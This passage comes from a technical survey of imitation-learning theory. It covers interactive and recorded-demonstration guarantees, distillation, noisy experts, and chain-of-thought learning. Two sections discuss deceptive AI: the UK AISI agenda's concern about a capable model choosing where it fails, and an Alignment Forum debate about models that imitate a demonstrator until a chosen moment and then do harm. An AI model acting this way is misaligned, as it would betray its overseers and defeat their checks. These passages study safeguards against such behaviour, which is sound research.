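| Always left | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| New random choice at every step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Either policy is wrong at least 98% of the time when the learner plays it. But over any sequence of rounds, one of the two policies would have been wrong on at most half of the visited states. A proper learner's regret is therefore at least 0.48.

Choosing a policy at random before each episode doesn't help, because the chosen policy determines the states and therefore the correct answers. In the mail filter example, a random choice worked because the spammer had to send the message before knowing which filter the learner would follow.

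In the last row, the learner draws a new policy at every step, choosing left with probability 25/49. This mixture has zero regret. On any fixed distribution of states, a mixture's expected loss is the weighted average of its members' losses. Li and Zhang can therefore use exponential weights to choose the mixture, which gives regret of order √(ln|Π|/n), plus sampling error.

The mixture drives poorly despite its low regret. It is wrong half the time because neither policy in the class resembles the expert and the in-class error in the bound is 1/2.

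Li and Zhang also give algorithms that don't keep a weight for every policy. These algorithms run an ordinary training routine several times, each time on the past data plus random examples, and mix the resulting policies. One version also uses an extra trial run to estimate the next loss. Because the environment stays the same, a small change in the mixture changes the distribution of states only slightly, so the estimate is good and the total regret stays bounded as the number of rounds grows. To reach an average regret of ε, this version needs about 1/ε rounds of interaction instead of 1/ε², though it still needs on the order of 1/ε² labels.

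These algorithms need a small set of states that includes, for every two policies in the class, a state where they differ. No finite set meets this condition for braking thresholds on a continuous scale. In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) later replaced the condition with a distribution d₀ from which the learner can sample. They assume that the states visited by any mixture of policies have a density of at most 1/σ relative to d₀, which makes the environment a smoothed adversary with a known base distribution. For σ = 0.1, using the grid of thresholds from the previous section leads to at most 322 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. This lowers the regret term for the braking policies from 25 reward units to 1.6.

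The algorithm in this later paper draws its random examples from d₀. In simulated control tasks, both this algorithm and a simpler variant that doesn't need d₀ did better than DAgger and training on recordings.

### Asking only when unsure

DAgger can require many labels, and it assumes the expert is always right. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) addresses both limitations with an algorithm called RAVIOLI. The expert is noisy, and the learner tries to match the policy π⋆ that always takes the expert's most likely action.

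When there are two actions, a function f⋆ with values between −1 and 1 can describe the expert. Its sign gives the more likely action, and its absolute value, the *margin*, is the difference between the two actions' probabilities. At a margin of 0.5, the expert picks the more likely action 75% of the time. The learner is given a class F that contains f⋆, and at each step it does the following.

1. It estimates f⋆ by online regression and takes the action given by the sign of the estimate f̂.
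2. It finds the largest difference Δ, in the current state, between f̂ and any function in F that stays close enough to the earlier estimates on the labelled states.
3. It asks the expert for a label only if |f̂| ≤ Δ, since the sign is then in doubt.

When the learner doesn't ask, its action is right with high probability. Suppose it asks, and its action is wrong in a state where the margin exceeds ε. Then f̂ and f⋆ have opposite signs, so they differ by more than ε, and the mistake adds at least ε² to the total squared error of the estimates. Up to a constant factor, that total is at most the regression's regret plus a logarithmic term for the noise. Dividing this bound by ε² therefore limits the number of such mistakes.

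Until its first deviation in an episode, the learner is on the path that π⋆ would have taken. The deviation costs at most H. Up to constants and logarithms, the total reward lost over all episodes is therefore at most

H Σₕ Tₕ(ε) + (H/ε²) Σₕ Reg(Fₕ),

where Tₕ(ε) is the number of episodes in which π⋆ would meet a margin of ε or less at step h, and Reg(Fₕ) is the total regret of the regression for that step. Under squared error, Reg(Fₕ) is of order ln|Fₕ| for a finite class, as the offset complexity shows.

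The expert's confidence therefore matters only along the path of π⋆. A human driver may be unsure what to do in a skid, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee if π⋆ never skids. The bound also holds even when u is not small. When the learner has only recordings of the expert, a noisy expert can make learning far harder, as the next section explains.

With 1,000 functions for each of 50 steps and a margin above 0.5 everywhere on that path, the loss is about 6.9 reward units per episode after 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is worse than the 3.7 units above, but it shrinks as 1/n, so after a million episodes it is 0.07, compared with 0.37 for the earlier bound.

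The bound on the number of labels also depends on the *eluder dimension* of F. At scale β, this is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁,…,x_m such that for every i, some fᵢ in F satisfies

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)| > β  and  Σ_{j<i} (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f⋆(xⱼ))² ≤ β².

(The full definition takes the largest such length over all scales above a given one.) Each fᵢ is close to the true function on all earlier inputs but not at xᵢ. The dimension therefore measures how often the learner can still be wrong about a new state after seeing many labels.

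The eluder dimension is of order d for linear functions of d features. For a finite class it is at most |F| − 1, and some simple classes reach this limit. One such class contains f⋆, which is 0 everywhere, and 999 other functions, each equal to 1 at its own point and 0 elsewhere. The learner can't use the label at one point to predict the label at the next, so the eluder dimension is 999, although the Littlestone dimension is only 1.

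Sekhari and colleagues bound the number of labels by multiplying the regression term in the bound by the eluder dimension. With an eluder dimension of 10, the example above would need up to about 690,000 labels. This is more than the 500,000 states in 10,000 episodes but only 1.4% of the states in a million episodes.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Even with one decision per round, there is a class of √n functions on which any learner that uses fewer than √n labels can have a total regret of √n or more. On Cartpole, a standard test in which the learner balances a pole on a cart, RAVIOLI did as well as methods that use a label at every step, while using far fewer labels.

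### One label per episode

If the expert makes no random errors and belongs to the class, much stronger bounds are possible. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) studies STAGGER, a version of DAgger in which the expert labels one randomly chosen step per episode. STAGGER chooses a mixture of policies by exponential weights with log loss, which is the same as Bayesian mixing.

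A short argument gives the rate. The expert's own policy has zero log loss, so the mixture's total log loss is at most ln|Π|. If the mixture gives the expert's action a probability p, its log loss is −ln p, which is at least 1 − p, the probability of a disagreement. The expected number of disagreements on the labelled states is therefore at most ln|Π|, and

E[J(π⋆) − J(π̂)] ≤ uH ln|Π| / n.

For 1,000 policies, 10,000 labels, H = 50 and u = 1, this is 0.035 reward units, about a hundredth of the general bound. Li and Zhang's theorem holds with high probability, and at 95% probability it gives 0.064.

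Interaction compares better with recordings when labels are counted one by one. If an interactive label costs no more than a recorded step, 10,000 labels cost no more than 200 recorded episodes. The bound for 200 recorded episodes, discussed in the next section, is about 1.7 reward units, ignoring constants. In general, if a label costs C times as much as a recorded step and R is the largest total reward in an episode, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 50 here.

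Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several tasks, STAGGER used half as many labels as training on recordings and performed as well or better. The advantage was smaller on the easier robots. The tasks have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Combining both kinds of data can work better than using either alone. The hybrid method first discards every policy that disagrees with the recordings, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Li and Zhang illustrate this with an agent walking along a cliff edge. A wrong step from the edge is fatal, and the expert occasionally steps onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, where an agent that doesn't know the way out stays for the rest of the episode.

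The expert never enters the rest area, so recordings don't show how to leave it. STAGGER's early policies keep falling off the cliff before they can learn much. The hybrid method learns the edge from recordings and needs only a few labels to learn the way out of the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, training on recordings did poorly even when they covered 80% of the slope. Starting with 800 recorded steps, the hybrid method needed far fewer labels than STAGGER.

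### Where the mistakes fall

All these guarantees limit an average. In the last example, STAGGER's average error is at most about 0.0007 per step, which allows 345 wrong actions in 10,000 episodes of 50 steps. Suppose one step in 10,000 is critical, such as a moment when a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff. A policy could then get all of the roughly 50 critical steps wrong without exceeding the limit. The factor u accounts for such steps only by becoming large, which weakens the bound for all the others.

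The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises this problem in its Alignment Team's research agenda. A typical result in learning theory guarantees success on a fraction 1 − ε of cases and treats the failures as random draws from the data distribution. For safety, the worst case is a capable model that can choose where it fails. The agenda suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single one decides the outcome. It also suggests continuing to train the model after deployment, but notes that this still leaves some errors and that a single dishonest answer could cause harm in high-stakes settings.

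### Imitation without resets

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) bounds the probability of particular events instead of an average. It also drops the assumption that the learner gets a new episode after each failure, since a driver with only one car can't start again after a crash. The environment and the demonstrator may both be random and depend on the entire past.

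Their learner starts with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It ranks the models from highest to lowest weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if two plausible models give "left" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 and "right" the rest, the learner goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1.

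Let w be the prior weight of the true model. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model remains plausible forever. While it does, the probability that the learner picks a given action without asking is at most the demonstrator's probability of picking it. If the learner asks with probability θ, each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. An event the demonstrator would never cause can't happen, and an unlikely event can become much more likely only if the learner asks often.

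Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks less and less often. With A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

In a simulated travel agency, the learner recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It chose from about 530,000 models. Over 20 runs of about 12,300 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

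The theorem is far weaker than this result suggests. For the travel agency, with equal prior weights, its upper bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The guarantee about unlikely events is also loose. With two actions, 1,000 equally weighted models and α/w = 0.05, it gives a nontrivial bound for an event in the first step only if the demonstrator's probability for that event is below about e^(−700,000). Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the poor dependence on w is a weakness. They also note that the list must contain the true demonstrator, which is often unrealistic, and that choosing α requires an estimate of w.

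*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion concerned models that imitate the demonstrator perfectly until a chosen moment and then do harm. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such models could make the learner ask the demonstrator too often. If N harmful models start with as much weight as the true one and each departs from it at a different time, the learner may need N answers to eliminate them all. Christiano thought the true model might take 100 more bits to describe than a harmful one, in which case there could be 2¹⁰⁰ harmful models, or about 10³⁰.

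Cohen replied that most wrong models would make different predictions early on, so a single answer would eliminate many of them. He also argued that no individual harmful model benefits from the models spreading out their deviations. Finally, he argued that a harmful model should usually be longer than the true one, because it has to predict the demonstrator and also compute when to deviate. Christiano disagreed with this last point because a program can be simpler than one of its own subroutines. For example, a short program may generate a much longer one and then run it.

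Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a learner that asks less often when the demonstrator isn't random. It assumes a known limit on the total prior weight of harmful models, and acts without asking only when the models that favour one action outweigh the others by more than this limit. Christiano agreed that this settled how many questions such a learner needs, but not whether the number is manageable. The number still depends on the ratio of the harmful models' weight to the true model's, and he thought this ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

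Evan Hubinger doubted that the method would carry over to neural networks, because gradient descent produces one network, not a ranked list of plausible models. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake, leaving the learner with no reason to ask the expert.

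## Imitation from recorded demonstrations

Often the learner can't query the expert and has only recordings. The expert drove every time, and the learner can't affect the recordings, so whole drives are independent draws from one distribution, even though the steps within a drive are not independent. If each whole drive counts as one example, the classical theory applies and the analysis doesn't need trees.

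Foster and colleagues analysed behaviour cloning in this way and removed a factor of H from its guarantee. They also concluded that, if the policy class contains the expert's policy, querying the expert has no general advantage over learning from recordings. Researchers have since looked for the limits of that conclusion.

### Whole episodes as examples

Under a policy π, an episode τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) has probability

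P^π(τ) = P(s₁) × Πₕ π(aₕ | sₕ) × Π_{h<H} P(sₕ₊₁ | sₕ, aₕ).

*Log-loss behaviour cloning* picks the policy π̂ in the class Π with the smallest total of −ln π(aₕ | sₕ) over all recorded steps. The environment's factors in an episode's probability are the same for every policy, so π̂ also gives the recorded episodes the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation with the n independent episodes as examples. Language models learn from text the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

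The natural measure of success is the *squared Hellinger distance* between the two distributions over episodes,

D²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if they have no episode in common. If Π is finite and contains π⋆, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(P^π̂, P^π⋆) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Log loss has no upper limit, but a short proof avoids this problem by taking square roots of likelihood ratios. For any π, the average of √(P^π(τ)/P^π⋆(τ)) over the expert's episodes is exactly 1 − D²/2, however large the ratio can get. Over n independent episodes, the product of these square roots averages at most e^(−nD²/2). If π fits the recordings at least as well as π⋆ does, the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most e^(−nD²/2). For a policy whose distance exceeds the bound, this probability is less than δ/|Π|,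 and summing these probabilities over the class gives the result.

With 1,000 policies, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.002 for episodes of any length.

For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues use a *log-loss cover*, a fixed list of policies such that every π in Π has some π′ on the list with

ln(π(a | s) / π′(a | s)) ≤ ε

for every state, action and step. If N(ε) is the size of the smallest such list, then

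D²(P^π̂, P^π⋆) ≤ inf_ε { 6 ln(2N(ε/H)/δ)/n + 4ε }.

The bound depends on the horizon H only through the tolerance ε/H, because errors in log probability add up over an episode. For policies that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score in d features, ln N(ε) is of order d ln(1/ε), so the bound grows only logarithmically with H. For much richer classes, it can grow as a power of H.

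### Deterministic experts

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let ρ be the probability that π̂ disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. ρ is the same whether π̂ or the expert chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until the first disagreement. An episode with a disagreement loses at most R, the largest total reward, so the imitation gap is at most Rρ.

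When π̂ drives, an episode with a disagreement has probability zero under the expert, so its term in D² is simply P^π̂(τ). These terms add up to ρ, so ρ ≤ D² and

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ R D² ≤ 2R ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

(Foster and colleagues state the first inequality for D² with an extra factor of 4, which this direct calculation avoids.)

The older analysis first bounds ε, the fraction of wrong actions in states the expert visits. Cloning with 0–1 loss makes ε of order ln|Π|/n, and a policy with error ε can earn up to RHε less reward than the expert. The bound on this gap is therefore of order RH ln|Π|/n, which grows as H² when each step can yield one unit of reward.

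Each step can be tight, but not both for the same policy. Suppose two policies each err on a fraction ε = 0.001 of steps, in episodes of H = 50 steps. The first policy's errors fill whole episodes, so it goes wrong in 0.1% of episodes. The second errs at most once per episode, so it goes wrong in 5% of them and can lose 50 times as much reward, but 5% of the recordings expose it. The older argument combines the loss of the second policy with the detection rate of the first.

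Cloning with 0–1 loss also achieves R ln|Π|/n if all policies are deterministic and π̂ fits every recorded action. Foster and colleagues argue that log loss is better when the fit is imperfect, because leftover error contributes RHε under 0–1 loss and only order Rε under log loss. But the factor of H arises because they measure the first error per step and the second per episode. Log loss has a firmer advantage in that it also works for stochastic policies.

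The braking policies of the previous section show how much a fixed source of states can help. Against arbitrary states, the regret term for these thresholds was 25 reward units. Here, the learner may choose any threshold that fits all the recordings. Each side of the expert's threshold has a shortest interval that an expert episode enters with probability at least ln(2/δ)/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, each interval contains a recorded state, so the learned threshold lies within one of them. For n = 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the imitation gap is then at most 50 × ln 40 / 10,000, or about 0.018 units.

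A log-loss cover gives no useful bound here because any two different thresholds produce opposite answers with certainty in some state. A useful bound requires counting disagreements in episodes directly.

### Experts who act at random

For a random expert, let Q(s, a) be the expected remaining reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert then continues. Let Δₕ be the average of Q(sₕ, ·) over the expert's possible actions, minus Q(sₕ, aₕ) for the action taken. While the expert drives, Δₕ is a martingale difference. The cross terms vanish, so the sum of the Δₕ has mean zero and variance

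σ² = Σₕ E[Δₕ²].

When the learner drives, the expected value of the same sum is the imitation gap. The gap is therefore a difference between averages of one quantity under two distributions, which the Hellinger distance controls. Up to constants, Foster and colleagues obtain

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ √(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln n × ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The variance σ² is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds R². If no single action raises or lowers the expected reward by more than u, σ² is at most u²H.

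The table gives the leading terms for 10,000 episodes of 50 steps, with R = 50 and 1,000 policies (or 1,000 choices at each step), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Case | Rate from recordings | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, older analysis | RH ln\|Π\|/n | 1.7 |
| Deterministic expert, whole episodes | R ln\|Π\|/n | 0.035 |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | RH ln\|Π₁\|/n | 1.7 |
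| Random expert, worst case | R √(ln\|Π\|/n) | 1.3 |
| Random expert, u = 1 | √(H ln\|Π\|/n) | 0.19 |

The slower rate for random experts is unavoidable. For every σ² between H and H², there is a problem with three states and two policies on which any learner, interactive or not, loses at least order √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8.

Foster and colleagues tested the dependence on H with neural networks, giving each imitator the same architecture as its expert. In a simulated walking task with 50 to 500 steps, with rewards scaled to keep the total constant, the gap did not grow with H. In the Atari game Beamrider, it fell slightly. It rose a little in a driving game and rose clearly in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute these increases to more complex experts, and the size of the expert networks' weights did grow with H. In the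 two tasks where they compared log loss with squared error, neither was clearly better.

### When questions help

With a deterministic expert, the DAgger-style guarantee of the previous section was uH ln|Π|/n, where u is the loss from one mistake. This is no better than R ln|Π|/n when R = H and u = 1. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive learner can improve on order H/n for every class, even with u = 1.

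For example, suppose each drive has a 1 in n chance of being on ice, and the two policies in the class differ only on ice, where each wrong action loses one unit of reward. With probability about 0.37, none of the n training drives is on ice, and the learner has to guess between the policies. Its expected loss is then about 0.18H/n. Asking questions doesn't help, because the learner can't choose which drives are on ice.

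Interaction can help a great deal for some policy classes. If the policy for each step has its own parameters, with 1,000 choices at each of 50 steps, ln|Π| is 345. The guarantee from recordings is then the 1.7 units in the table, while the guarantee for an interactive learner with u = 1 is 0.035 units. However, most practical imitation systems share parameters across steps.

Interaction also helps when part of the expert's behaviour is complicated but unimportant. In a two-step example, the expert's first action is random and hard to model, but a simple second action can correct any first one. A learner that is restricted to Π and has only recordings needs a number of episodes proportional to ln|Π|, while DAgger learns the correction from a number of episodes that doesn't depend on |Π|.

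In another example, one state reveals which policy the expert follows, but the expert never visits it. A learner that deliberately visits this state identifies the expert's policy after a few episodes. DAgger doesn't look for such states and still has a gap of order H/n. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

### Policy classes that lack the expert

A small network may be unable to represent a large one, and a robot may lack information that its human teacher used. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study such *misspecified* classes. They ask for a guarantee of the form

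D²(P^π̂, P^π⋆) ≤ C × min_{π∈Π} D²(P^π, P^π⋆) + a term that vanishes as n grows.

Choosing between policies by log loss can give the worse one. Suppose policy A copies the expert perfectly in 99% of episodes and tosses a coin between two actions at every step of the rest. Policy B takes the wrong action 0.5% of the time at every step. In episodes of H = 50 steps, the average log loss per episode is 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B, but B makes a mistake in 22% of episodes, compared with only 1% for A. Both losses grow in proportion to H, so B still has the lower log loss in longer episodes, even though it makes a mistake in a larger share of them.

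In general, C is at least of order H for log loss, even if no policy gives very small probabilities. If policies can give an expert action probability zero, C can be infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce C to order H, up to logarithms, by smoothing the loss, which requires the expert's action probabilities, and adding a validation step. They also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the usual interactive methods, can do better than order H.

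The ρ-estimator achieves a constant C from recordings alone, so the recordings contain enough information and the difficulty is computational. The estimator compares policies on whole episodes, but it requires solving a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, which is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for the linear-score policies above has a C that grows much more slowly than every power of H. When there are only two possible tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves C = ⌈H/K⌉ for any constant K.

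This holds if the aim is to match the expert's distribution. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that the distance between distributions can be a poor guide to reward. On competition mathematics problems, they compared a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one trained on its outputs. Their response lengths alone implied a total variation distance of at least 30%, but their accuracies differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

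The first experiments tested the case in which the class contains the expert. The expert was trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model as the student, and the experiments compared two ways of imitating it. Supervised fine-tuning is log-loss cloning on the expert's answers. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and the expert assigns probabilities to them. On an arithmetic puzzle and two mathematics data sets, fine-tuning matched the expert, and distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than fine-tuning. This agrees with the theory of Foster and colleagues.

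When the class lacks the expert, recordings can fail even at H = 1, with a whole answer as one action. Let π̄ be the best policy in the student's class, and let K be the largest ratio of π̄'s probability for an answer to the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues construct problems on which both the teacher and π̄ are always correct, but any learner with n recordings loses at least order

min{1, K ln|Π| / n}.

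For instance, a teacher might solve 99.9% of problems with a short argument that the student can't reproduce, and the remaining 0.1% with a longer method that the student can learn. Then K is about 1,000, and the expression is 0.69 even with 10,000 recordings and 1,000 policies.

Distillation can avoid this loss if the teacher's scores reflect the reward. Suppose the teacher's score for answer y to prompt x is αr(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x), where r is the reward and h contains the teacher's other preferences. If no student policy whose average score is within ε of the best gains more than δ over π̄ through h, then every such policy has a reward within (ε + δ)/α of π̄'s.

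Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with points in the plane, where a point's reward is 1 if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The teacher draws points around (−2, 2). If the student's centre must have horizontal coordinate 0, distillation puts it at (0, 2) and the expected reward is 0.977. If the centre's two coordinates must be equal, distillation puts it at (0, 0) and the expected reward is 0.5.

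With n answers drawn from a base model, the shortfall in the average score is of order

√(K₂V² ln|Π|/n) + K₁V ln|Π|/n,

where V bounds the score, and K₁ and K₂ measure how well the base model covers π̄. The cost therefore depends on the student's starting point instead of the teacher's habits.

The choice of teacher still affects the student's accuracy. In one experiment, one 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a smaller student's accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another of the same size raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound was lower for the teacher that helped more, but estimating it requires the rewards, which an imitation learner normally lacks.

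### Recordings of a noisy expert

The learner above was compared with the random expert itself, including its noise. When the noise consists of mistakes, such as a human driver's slips or a model's random errors, the aim is to do as well as the expert would without them. Sekhari and colleagues showed in 2023 that the number of recordings needed for this can grow exponentially with H, even though interaction avoids such growth.

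Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give rates for an expert who follows (1 − η)π⋆ + ην, where η is the noise level and ν is the distribution of the noise. If the learner knows both and all policies are deterministic, a version of log-loss cloning satisfies, up to constants,

D²(P^π̂, P^π⋆) ≤ (1 − η)^(−H−2) ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

They also prove that an exponential dependence on H is unavoidable for any learner that uses only recordings.

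A corridor of 50 steps, in which any wrong action leads to a dead end, shows where the exponential comes from. If 20% of the expert's actions are wrong, only about one recording in 56,000 reaches the last step, so 10,000 recordings probably include no example of it. An interactive learner that has learned the first 49 actions can walk to the last step and ask the expert what to do there. The expert is right about 80% of the time, so asking a few times is enough. When η is well below 1/H, most recordings contain no mistakes and the exponential factor is small.

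For known noise and general policies, Sriraman and colleagues give an interactive algorithm, NAIL, for which the expected D² is at most of order

(H/(1 − η)) √(ln|Π| / n).

NAIL uses exponential weights on the log loss of the expert's answers, so online regret is useful again. On some problems, any interactive learner needs at least order ηH/((1 − η)²ε²) episodes to reach an error of ε, so the number of episodes still depends polynomially on H in general.

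If the expert is deterministic, the learner doesn't need to know the noise. Suppose η is at most α, and the noise gives no action a probability above κ. The expert's intended action then beats every other by a margin of at least 1 − α(1 + κ). If this margin is positive, a second algorithm achieves an expected D² of order

ln|Π| / ((1 − α(1 + κ))² n).

With α = 0.2, κ = 0.01, 1,000 policies, 10,000 episodes and R = 50, this corresponds to a loss of about 0.05 reward units, ignoring constants. For recordings, the bound on D² at η = 0.2 and H = 50 is 76, which is useless because D² can't exceed 2.

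In one experiment, small language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7, showing each intermediate sum. When the expert's demonstrations had no errors, models trained by behavior cloning learned fastest. When each token had a 20% chance of corruption and every token after the first error was random, models trained by cloning or standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions, while those trained with practical variants of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. These variants differ from standard distillation mainly in that the student always writes its most probable token.

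In a second test, on school mathematics, the teacher sampled so randomly that its accuracy was 0%, and the student learned only with one NAIL variant. With less random sampling, all the interactive methods beat cloning. However, the student was smaller than the teacher, so the result may be due to misspecification, meaning that the student's policy class did not contain the teacher's policy.

### What a distillation teacher reveals

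On-policy distillation commonly minimises the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(P^π ‖ P^π⋆) = E_{τ∼P^π} ln(P^π(τ) / P^π⋆(τ)).

It heavily penalises a student for answers that the teacher would hardly ever give, but lets it ignore some of the teacher's answers. This suits a student too small to imitate everything. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, look for guarantees of the form

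KL(P^π̂ ‖ P^π⋆) ≤ C₁ × min_{π∈Π} KL(P^π ‖ P^π⋆) + C₂ ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Let K_π be the sum, over an episode, of the KL divergences between the student's and the teacher's action distributions. One assumption is that E[K_π²] ≤ B E[K_π] when the student π chooses the actions. A stronger assumption is that P^π(τ) ≤ e^M P^π⋆(τ) for every feasible episode τ, meaning the student is at most e^M times as likely as the teacher π⋆ to produce it. The table gives the orders of the two factors, C₁ and C₂, using the best C₂ and the smallest C₁ possible with it.

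| Who writes the episodes | What the teacher reveals | Assumption | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student or teacher | Probabilities of all actions | E[K_π²] ≤ B E[K_π] | B | B |
| Teacher | Probability of the action taken | P^π ≤ e^M P^π⋆ | M | M |
| Student | Probability of the action taken | P^π ≤ e^M P^π⋆ | Not determined | At least Mm/ln(em) |

In the last row, m is the smallest of the number of actions, |Π| and e^M. Recordings are better than interaction here because a teacher that writes its own answers shows which tokens it prefers, while a student that asks about one token at a time may never ask about the right one. With 1,000 policies, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and M = 10, m is 1,000 and the lower bound on C₂ is about 126 times M, ignoring constants. The bounds in the table may still depend on length, even though H doesn't appear in them, because B and M may grow with H.

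Liu and colleagues also show that common DAgger-style objectives can leave the learner stuck with a bad policy. In a two-step example, the bad policy often visits a state where a nearly perfect policy would do poorly. The good policy rarely reaches that state, but it looks worse on the bad policy's episodes, so the learner keeps the bad one. The optimal algorithm gives such a state less weight when evaluating the good policy. A similar problem affects learning from recordings, where capping each episode's total divergence at 1 restores the best rate.

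### Continuous actions

The argument for deterministic experts depends on exact agreement. If the expert steers by 3 degrees and the learner by 3.01, they disagree in every episode and D² is 2, although the car may drive equally well. Some randomness in the expert's actions makes the distance less sensitive to small differences. For Gaussian actions whose means differ by 0.01, the squared distance at one step is 0.0025 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but almost 2 if it is 0.001.

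A small difference between the imitator's actions and the expert's can also have a large effect. Suppose a system doubles its position at every step and then adds the action. The expert starts at 0 and always plays 0, so the recordings never show how the expert would correct a deviation. An imitator that always plays 0.001 has almost no error on the recordings, but its position is about 1 after ten steps and over 1,000 after twenty.

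This system is unstable, but errors can also compound in stable systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors exponentially larger in H than its error on the expert's data, even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially. The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's data. It does not rule out smaller errors with more complex imitators, such as those that use more than the current state, or with data that are sufficiently spread out.

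### Chains of thought with adversarial prompts

Recorded demonstrations come from a fixed source, so trees are unnecessary. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a problem where the prompts have no fixed source. A fixed but unknown rule reads a string of zeros and ones and appends one token. The rule is applied M times, starting from a prompt, and the last token is the answer. In every round, an opponent chooses a prompt, which may depend on the learner's past mistakes, and the learner predicts the answer. The number of mistakes depends on the Littlestone dimension d of the class of rules.

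If the learner sees all M tokens after each round, it can make at most d mistakes, however long the chain is, by running Littlestone's algorithm with whole chains in place of labels. The usual argument still works because two different chains match up to some point, and the rules that generated them give different next tokens for the string up to that point. The result also holds for larger vocabularies, even infinite ones.

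Online-to-batch conversion gives a guarantee for independent prompts. On the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε prompts with their full chains are enough to reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ, for any M. An earlier bound had an extra factor of ln M.

If the learner sees only the final token, the number of mistakes can grow with M, but at most logarithmically. Let m be the Littlestone dimension of the functions from prompts to answers. Replacing each prompt in the deepest tree with its M separate token choices gives a tree of depth mM, on which the class produces at least 2^m different paths. The sequential Sauer–Shelah bound limits the number of such paths, so

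2^m ≤ (emM/d)^d.

For d = 10, this allows at most 153 mistakes for chains of 1,000 tokens and 260 for chains of a million, compared with 10 when the learner sees every token.

Some classes show logarithmic growth. In one construction, each rule differs from a common default on a single string, so d = 1. That difference triggers a chain containing the binary digits of a hidden number, and chains from different prompts end on different digits. A learner can read the number from one full chain, but if it sees only answers, it has to find the number digit by digit. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every growth rate between constant and logarithmic occurs for some class.

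For rules that apply a linear threshold to the last d tokens, the mistake bound is of order d² whether or not the learner sees the full chain. But seeing the chain makes the computation much easier. A polynomial-time learner that sees full chains makes order d² ln d mistakes, whereas under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time learner that sees only the answers can make only polynomially many mistakes.

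All these bounds assume a deterministic rule, whereas language models usually sample their tokens. For every odd M, Doron-Arad and colleagues construct two random rules that can be learned one token at a time with bounded total regret. But a learner that sees only the final tokens can have a total regret of order 2^M over about 4^M rounds.
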